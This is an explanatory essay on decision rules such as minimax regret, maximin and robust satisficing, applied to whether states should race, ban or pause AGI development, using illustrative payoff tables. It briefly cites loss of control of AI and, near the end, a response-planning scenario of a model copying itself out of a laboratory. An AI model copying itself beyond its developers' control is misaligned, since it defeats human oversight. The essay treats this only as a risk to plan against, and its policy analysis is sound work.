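Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the view that a powerful state, usually the United States, should build AGI as fast as it can for its own benefit. They count a state as being in a "race" if the aim of building AGI before others mainly drives its AI policy, and they argued in 2025 that no such race was yet under way. They start with a table that represents the case for racing, then revise it in three steps. Each number is the payoff to one of two identical states. The regrets in the last two columns are not theirs.

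| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race | Largest regret, racing | Largest regret, not racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation is possible | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They lower the payoff of a two-sided race because haste increases several dangers, including preventive war and loss of control. Some of those dangers call for laws and diplomacy, which take time. Haste also hampers safety research, because if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

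They lower the payoff of winning because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A one-step lead might not be enough, and the loser could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. The winner could also lose control of its own AI. They raise the payoff when neither state races because the two states could then work together to reduce the remaining risks. States could agree on safety tests, verify each other's compliance and punish violations, perhaps with economic sanctions.

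The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the last row, each state does best to copy the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's case of high risk. Minimax regret favours not racing only in this row, because the third revision raises the benchmark from 3 to 5 when the rival doesn't race, which gives racing a regret of 2. This argument, like the running example, depends heavily on whether cooperation is really available.

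But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of these numbers matters, so minimax regret can't properly use them. If racing alone were worth 4.5 in the last row instead of 3, the order of the four outcomes would be the same. Racing's largest regret, however, would fall to 0.5, below the 1 for not racing, and the rule would favour racing.

In the last row, a race between both states is worth 1 and letting the rival win is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure this order is right, because human extinction could be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a two-sided race were worth −10, not racing would be better whatever the rival did, and it would have no regret. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely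 to race.

### Preparing too early or too late

An argument that Sarma and colleagues call common is close to minimax regret, though it doesn't use the term. It compares two mistakes a government could make. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government hasn't prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and officials may have to improvise rules. If the government prepares in the 2020s and AGI arrives only in 2050, it has built testing facilities and hired technical experts too soon, but both would be useful anyway. The first mistake looks much worse, so the government should prepare.

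In numbers chosen only for illustration, failing to prepare might have a regret of 80 if AGI comes early, and preparing might have a regret of 20 if it comes late. If these are the only two options, minimax regret favors preparing, however unlikely early AGI is.

Sarma and colleagues also give the reply that money and attention spent on speculative dangers aren't available for present ones, and that premature rules could favour large companies over small ones, obstruct openly available models and discourage research. These losses are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument for guarding against catastrophe could also justify almost any amount of spending, since one can always point to a possible catastrophe.

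Minimax regret doesn't fully escape that last criticism. Let x be the amount of preparation, from 0 to a maximum of M. If AGI comes early, each unit of preparation that the government left out costs 80. If it comes late, each unit that it carried out costs 20. The two regrets are equal when

80(M − x) = 20x

which gives x = 0.8M. The rule stops short of the maximum, but it recommends four fifths of the largest programme that anyone puts on the menu, so the answer depends on the top of the range, as it did for the pace of development.

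Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures useful on any timeline, such as the capacity to test AI systems and track their progress. Such measures add a third option with a fairly small regret in each state, much as differential slowdown does in the running example. For security, though, they largely accept the original argument and advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They disclose that language models drafted most of their report under human direction and review. They do not estimate the size of either mistake.

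The argument is also about preparing rather than pausing. A government could hire experts and test models while its companies kept racing, so even if preparing too early does little harm, pausing too early might do much more.

There may be no published minimax regret table for an AI pause. To make one, an analyst would have to name a decision maker and list their options. The analyst would also have to put human extinction, domination by a rival and years of delay in curing diseases on a single scale.

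## Whether menu dependence is a fault, and which rules avoid it

Philosophers tell a story about Sidney Morgenbesser, who taught at Columbia University, ordering dessert. The waitress offers him apple pie or blueberry pie, and he asks for apple. She comes back and says the kitchen also has cherry. He says that in that case he'll have the blueberry.

A government that follows minimax regret chooses Race over a permanent ban when those are the only options, but switches to the ban when a conditional pause is also available. It resembles the diner in the story who orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Cherry pie has no obvious bearing on the choice between apple and blueberry, and critics of minimax regret see the pause in the same way. Defenders of the rule have to explain why an option the government rejects should affect its choice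 between the other two.

### What the switches can cost

One objection to a pattern of choice is that somebody could profit from it. Suppose an adviser can add the pause to the menu or remove it, and charges f points for each change of policy. The government starts with Race. While the pause is available, Race's largest regret is 80 − f and the ban's is 60 + f, so the government switches to the ban if f is less than 10. Once the adviser removes the pause, keeping the ban has a largest regret of 60 − f and returning to Race has one of 40 + f, so the government switches back for the same values of f. If f is 9, it ends up with its original policy and 18 fewer points in every state.

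Nobody sells policies this way, but changing policy still takes time and money. A government that repeatedly set up and closed an inspectorate for the ban would lose about as much, even with nobody exploiting it.

The argument is a reason not to apply the rule mechanically and repeatedly to whatever menu somebody presents. A government that sees what the adviser is doing can refuse to go along, and one that chooses only once can't be exploited this way. So the argument doesn't show that either choice, taken alone, was wrong.

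A chooser can also get into trouble without an opponent. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, describes an investor who can sell a share now, for a net gain of 0, or hold it. The price will first rise by 5 or fall by 7. After a rise, it will go up by 14 or down by 4, and after a fall, up by 11 or down by 9. Her minimax regret plan is to hold the share now, then keep it if the price rises and sell it if it falls. The largest regret of that plan is 11.

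Suppose the price falls. She can no longer sell at the original price, so she compares selling at a loss of 7 with holding on. Her largest regret would be 11 if she sells, which happens if the price recovers, and 9 if she holds, which happens if it falls again. She therefore holds, against her plan. If she had kept the early sale she passed up in the benchmark, the largest regret from holding would have been 16, and she would have sold.

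Hayashi proves that the conflict is general. If a chooser looks only at what lies ahead, and her earlier and later selves agree about every plan, her choices can't depend on the menu at all. His test of agreement is hypothetical, since it compares the plans each self would pick if her choice were final, and in real life only one of them can make a final choice. Someone who doesn't mind disagreeing with her past self can therefore accept the proof and keep the rule.

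Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that anyone can divide a policy indefinitely into different ways of carrying it out, so the number of options on a menu is largely arbitrary. Adding an exact copy of an option causes no problem for minimax regret, because the copy raises no benchmark. But adding a variant that would be excellent in one state and terrible in the others does cause a problem, as the Crash programme showed.

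### Sen's reasons for attending to the menu

Sen thought that sensible people often let a menu affect their choices. Suppose an acquaintance invites you to tea and you would rather go than stay at home. If he invites you to tea or cocaine, you may well stay at home, because you have learned something about him from the longer menu. Morgenbesser might similarly have reasoned that a kitchen that stocks cherries probably makes its fruit pies with care.

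A menu can also change what an act means. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. Going without food counts as fasting only if food is available.

The argument about information doesn't justify the switch from Race to the ban. News that a pause has become possible may well be evidence about rivals, but that evidence would favour the pause. It would be odd to learn that rivals will accept inspections and conclude that nobody should ever build advanced AI. The effect of adding the Crash programme is even harder to defend this way. If ministers seriously propose an all-out effort without precautions, that is a reason to worry about how they would run Race, yet adding the programme to the menu changes the minimax-regret choice from the slowdown to Race.

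The argument about meaning is stronger. Racing involves refusing a workable pause only when the menu includes one, not when the only alternative is a permanent ban. If the world turned out to be Hard, an inquiry would surely judge a government more harshly for having refused a pause, but the refusal itself would not make the people living in that world any worse off. If we count the blame as a reduction in Race's payoff, we can ask how large it would have to be. Race loses to the ban on the two-option menu only if its payoff in Hard falls below −20, so the blame would have to subtract more than 20 points, a fifth of the difference between a catastrophe and the best possible result. A minister might privately give it that much weight, but it is hard to see why a public analysis should.

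### Hayashi's case for regret

Hayashi defends menu dependence by arguing that regret measures how wrong a decision could turn out to be, and that a choice is wrong only if the chooser could have made a better one. Whether a choice is wrong therefore depends on which options were available.

He illustrates this with a choice of how much of an action to take, from none to all. Taking the full action gains a in one state and loses b in the other. Suppose a is 100 and b is 10. Maximin means doing nothing, even though the possible loss is small. Maximising expected value almost always means doing all of it or none, and either could be a serious mistake. Minimax regret means doing about 91% of it, which limits the largest regret to about 9.

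Suppose the largest possible action doubles in scale, so that it could gain 200 or lose 20. A rule that ignores the menu might leave a chooser at the middling amount she had settled on, though she could now miss more than 100 points in the good state. Under minimax regret, she doubles that amount. The earlier example about pace has the same structure. When the fastest possible pace rises from 1 to 1.5, the largest regret of someone who stays at 0.43 rises from 34 to 64 points.

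In a second paper, *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008), he derives a family of regret-based rules from axioms. One special case is minimax regret over a set of probability estimates, and another is a smoother rule that doesn't depend only on the worst case. Someone who follows these rules can dislike regret and still judge some states more likely than others. He stresses that such a person can also calculate correctly, remember everything and be unaffected by how the options are worded. Menu dependence therefore needn't come from confusion, though this leaves open whether a government ought to have such preferences.

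Hayashi's standard is natural for an official who will face critics with hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad quote researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who recommend using regret because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think this desire should matter much less than keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice. They also argue that regret is the wrong measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned at the same moment that nobody could have prevented it.

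They are right about the word, but a disaster that no option prevents gives no reason to choose one option over another, which was Savage's point against maximin. The AI example has a different problem. In Hard, racing leads to 0 and the ban leads to 40 whether or not a pause is available, so the ban prevents the same disaster on both menus. The 40 points that the pause adds to Race's regret measure a missed opportunity to do better than the ban. Somebody who wants to avoid disasters, rather than embarrassment, has no reason to care about those points.

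### A fixed benchmark

The most direct way to avoid menu dependence is to choose a benchmark for each state once and keep it when the menu changes, as in the remedy for forgone options. Adding an option then can't change the order of the old ones, and pairwise choices can't form a cycle.

If the benchmark is the best payoffs in the four-option table, which are 100 in Easy, 80 in Hard and 90 in Backfire, the largest regrets are 80 for Race, 60 for the ban, 90 for the pause and 30 for the slowdown. The ban then beats Race whether or not the pause is available, so their ranking no longer reverses.

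A supporter of racing will ask why the benchmark leaves out the Crash programme. If the Easy benchmark is 180, the largest regrets are 80 for Race, 90 for both the pause and the slowdown, and 140 for the ban. Race then has the lowest maximum regret on every menu that includes it, even menus without the Crash programme.

The dispute is then about how to set the benchmark. With benchmarks of 100 in Easy and 90 in Backfire, Race beats the ban if the Hard benchmark is below 60 and loses if it is above. With a Hard benchmark of 80, Race beats the ban once the Easy benchmark passes 120. There is no neutral way to set these figures. A benchmark that covers every option ever proposed includes the Crash programme. One that covers only what the government could carry out changes whenever the government's powers do, much as the menu did.

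Setting the benchmark at 100 in every state, which may look impartial, turns the rule into maximin. When every payoff is subtracted from the same number, the option with the highest worst payoff has the smallest maximum shortfall. A fixed-benchmark rule can therefore differ from maximin only if the benchmarks differ between states, and people will argue about those differences.

The repair still has some value. If a commission set three benchmark figures in public before anyone submitted options, lobbyists would have to argue about the figures themselves, which is harder to do quietly than adding an option.

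### Median regret

Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who worry about manipulation should measure regret against the median payoff in each state instead of the best one. An extreme option then has little influence, because raising the top payoff doesn't change the median.

With only Race and the ban on the menu, the median lies halfway between their payoffs. Race's largest regret is 20 and the ban's is 30, so the rule selects Race. Adding the pause makes the medians 90 in Easy and 40 in both Hard and Backfire. A negative regret means the option does better than the median.

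| Option | Easy | Hard | Backfire | Largest median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −10 | 40 | −50 | 40 |
| Permanent ban | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Conditional pause | 0 | −40 | 40 | 40 |

Race and the pause tie, and the ban comes last, so adding the pause no longer makes the ban win. Measuring regret from the average payoff would still make the ban win, because its largest regret would be 36.7, compared with 40 for Race and 43.3 for the pause.

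Median regret also gives the same choice when the Crash programme is added. On the four-option menu, the slowdown is never below the median, so its largest regret is 0 and it wins. Its largest regret stays at 0 when the Crash programme is added at 180, and would stay there even at 1,800.

But an advocate can manipulate the median by listing an option more than once. Suppose a supporter of the ban lists it twice on the three-option menu, perhaps with two different agencies in charge. The medians become 65, 40 and 40. Race and the pause still have a largest regret of 40, but the ban's drops to 25, so the ban wins. Median regret therefore protects against exaggerated claims about extreme options, but it loses ordinary minimax regret's immunity to duplicates, which are easier to invent.

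Anderson and Zachary show that it can also fail when a planner picks from a list of projects whose costs simply add up. In one of their examples, minimax regret approves projects X and Y when they are the only two available, but approves nothing when a third project, Z, is added to the list.

### Weighted regret

In the three-option menu, the pause loses only because of its regret of 90 in Backfire. Someone who thinks Backfire is less plausible than the other states may want to give that regret less weight.

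Halpern and Leung's weighted rule, which the student used to plan for her exam, allows this because it multiplies each regret by the weight of its scenario before comparing the options' largest regrets. If Easy and Hard have a weight of 1 and Backfire has a weight of w, the pause's largest weighted regret is the larger of 90w and 10. The ban's is still 60, because that regret occurs in Easy, so the pause wins whenever w is below two thirds. If the slowdown is also available, with its largest regret of 30, w has to be below one third.

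The weights can come from evidence. When Halpern and Leung's delivery robot falls downstairs, it has no reason to think one broken cake more likely than ten, or the reverse, so both hypotheses get a weight of 1, and under the rule it should stop and count. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 of the 1,000 cakes are intact. The chance of that was 90% if one cake was broken and about 35% if ten were, so the weight on ten falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret is now roughly 3,900 for carrying on and 4,999 for counting, so the robot should carry on. As evidence accumulates, one hypothesis comes to dominate and the rule turns into ordinary expected value.

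A government could learn about Backfire in a similar way. Suppose rivals pass every inspection during a one-month trial pause, and the chance of this was 90% in Easy and Hard but only 50% in Backfire. The weight on Backfire would fall to 5/9, and the pause's largest weighted regret would then be 50, below the ban's 60.

That calculation doesn't need an initial estimate of how likely Backfire is, which is an advantage when forecasters disagree. But it does need estimates of how likely rivals are to behave in particular ways in each state. Halpern and Leung warn that this way of updating makes sense only if the process that produces the evidence stays the same. Rivals who behave well for a month while they have little to gain by cheating may behave differently later.

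Weighting doesn't remove menu dependence either, and Halpern and Leung don't claim it does. For any weight on Backfire above two thirds, adding the pause still switches the choice from Race to the ban.

### Maximin and its critics

Maximin depends on neither the menu nor probabilities, so it is the obvious choice for anyone who wants to avoid both. It suits Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't attach probabilities to them.

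The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, has used these conditions, along with a requirement that the threats be realistic, to defend a precautionary principle for climate change and genetically modified crops.

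One objection is that these conditions make the rule trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify escaping a possible catastrophe when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Few real policies require so little. Eliminating the worst cases from AI by not building it would also eliminate enormous gains in income, health and safety. A society that considered only worst cases could also bankrupt itself if it faced many hazards. If it faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability that were each expensive to prevent, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for lesser dangers that were almost certain to happen.

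Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin, since it means giving up any gain, however probable, to avoid a slightly worse result, however improbable. The reply is that under Knightian uncertainty the chooser has no probabilities to ignore. The objection is stronger when people know roughly what the probabilities are. For instance, if we leave out Backfire and use the two groups' forecasts of 0.12% and 20% as limits on the probability of Hard, Race averages at least 80 and the ban always averages 40. Between these two, a cautious chooser who goes by the lowest average within those limits takes Race, although plain maximin takes the ban. If all four options are available, she takes the pause, whose lowest average is 88.

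The probability of an AI disaster within 50 years that we infer from a person's choices may have as little evidence behind it as one we infer from a dog that runs from a strange noise, and nobody would base a policy on the latter. So although Milton Friedman, among others, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists on the ground that we can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, those probabilities may be too poorly supported to guide policy.

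A more damaging objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty seems to be rare, because regulators can usually at least put limits on a probability. But new technologies are among the most likely exceptions, and AI is plausibly one of them. Someone who accepts all these objections could still think strong precautions are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, nobody can say how likely it is, and waiting to find out would be rash.

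Even without probabilities, a regulator can compare two options' worst cases and see how much the safer option gives up. In the running example, choosing the ban over Race under maximin raises the worst payoff from 0 to 40 but gives up 60 points in Easy and 50 in Backfire. The case for the slowdown on the four-option menu is much stronger, because the slowdown guarantees 50 and gives up only 10, 30 and 20 points in the three states.

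Those last three numbers are the slowdown's regrets. Rawls's condition about caring little for further gains amounts to requiring that the maximin choice have small regrets, so this way of deciding when to use maximin depends on the menu, even though maximin itself doesn't. Adding the Crash programme at 180 raises the slowdown's regret in Easy to 90 points, and a person who followed maximin only because it gave up little would have to reconsider.

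### Robust satisficing

It may be better to choose the option that gives a satisfactory result across the widest range of possibilities than the one with the best worst case. Mogensen and Thorstad examine this rule, called *robust satisficing*, for decisions with very long-term effects.

They compare robust satisficing to approval voting, with each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Under an older rule, the *domain criterion*, each voter chooses only the option it ranks best, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins, but if two versions of it are offered, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax then wins with 40%. Under approval voting, people can vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of one version can usually vote for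 the other as well.

The protection holds only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. Suppose an option is acceptable in a state if its regret there is at most 60. With only Race and the ban available, both are acceptable in all three states. Adding the pause raises Race's regret in Hard to 80, and the ban is then the only option acceptable in every state. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret-based threshold that RAND's researchers normally use and propose an absolute one, which satisfies the contraction property.

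With a threshold of 45 points in the running example, the slowdown is satisfactory in all three states, Race and the pause in two each, and the ban in none. The table compares the rules as the menu grows. The weighted rule gives Backfire half weight, and the Crash programme has a payoff of 180 in Easy.

| Rule | Race and ban | Pause added | Slowdown also added | Crash programme also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
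| Minimax regret | Race | Ban | Slowdown | Race |
| Fixed benchmark (100, 80, 90) | Ban | Ban | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Fixed benchmark (180, 80, 90) | Race | Race | Race | Race |
| Median regret | Race | Race or pause | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Weighted regret | Race | Pause | Slowdown | Race or Crash programme |
| Maximin | Ban | Ban | Slowdown | Slowdown |
| Equal probabilities | Race | Race | Slowdown | Slowdown |
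| Satisficing at 45 | Race | Race or pause | Slowdown | Slowdown |

When the slowdown is added to the menu, seven of the eight rules select it, but this agreement is due more to the invented payoffs than to the rules. Five still select it when the Crash programme is also available. The rules' choices differ most in the second column, where every option has a serious weakness.

The choice of threshold affects the result as much as the choice of benchmark did. At 40 points or less, the ban is satisfactory in every state and beats both Race and the pause. At 60, Race, the pause and the slowdown tie, because each is satisfactory in two states. At 85, Race wins alone. The practical advantage of a threshold is that people can debate what counts as an acceptable future without first agreeing on the best one, but a government that wanted to race could call 40 points unacceptable.

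Counting the states in which an option is satisfactory also treats them as equally important. If Hard is split into two states, loss of control and misuse, the pause is satisfactory in three states out of four and Race in only two, which breaks their tie. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that this seems to assume equal probabilities without saying so. They offer a possible answer for the version that counts sets of probabilities. If the evidence doesn't single out one set as correct, the sets aren't rival possibilities, and measuring how many favour an option doesn't assign a probability to anything. They admit that this answer doesn't work for states, because exactly one state is true.

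### Regret as a tool for designing options

RAND's use of regret comes from *robust decision making*, a method Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed there around 2000. It uses regret mainly to find where each option fails, and leaves the final choice to people.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study, by David Robalino and Lempert, of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and both together. The researchers built a computer model in which many different energy users make decisions that affect the economy and, later, each other. The model had too many uncertain quantities to try every combination, so a search program selected 1,611 plausible combinations. The researchers then varied the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in each future.

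This identified the conditions that favoured each policy. The combination could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technology became more worthwhile as it spread or people learned about it by using it. The researchers also mapped which policy was best at different probabilities, so readers could see how confident they would need to be to switch policies. Finally, they searched the full range of possibilities for futures in which their recommendation failed. Analysts can use such failures to design a new option and repeat the exercise.

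Menu dependence does less harm when analysts use regret to look for new options. If they started with Race, the ban and the pause, they would notice Race's regret of 80 in Hard and the pause's regret of 90 in Backfire. They would then look for an option that kept most of the benefit of extra time without the danger of a rush, and might come up with the differential slowdown. A new option can still raise a benchmark and change where the others appear to fail, but the analysts expect to recalculate anyway. Menu dependence becomes a problem again if someone treats the option with the lowest maximum regret in the final round as the answer.

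Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has long-run evidence that the method leads to better decisions, because the policies it is meant for take decades to play out. Existing studies look at how people use and perceive it. Lempert (2025) makes a more political case in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust when the experts are sure to be surprised, and that using several models and involving the public in the search for robust policies could repair that trust.

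In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes applying robust decision making to AI. Mengesha argues that laboratories' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Robust decision making would test strategies against hundreds of possible futures, so people who disagreed about the probabilities of those futures could still discuss which strategies performed well across them.

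Mengesha's main suggestion is a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself further. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also have to post bonds, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised.

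If one of the scenarios were a pause by a leading developer, the plans would provide some evidence about Backfire, the state that determines whether the conditional pause can win. If a rival filed a plan to stop as well and put up a large bond, a government would have grounds for giving Backfire less weight. A plan without a bond would be much weaker evidence, because a rival that meant to race would have every reason to file the same plan.
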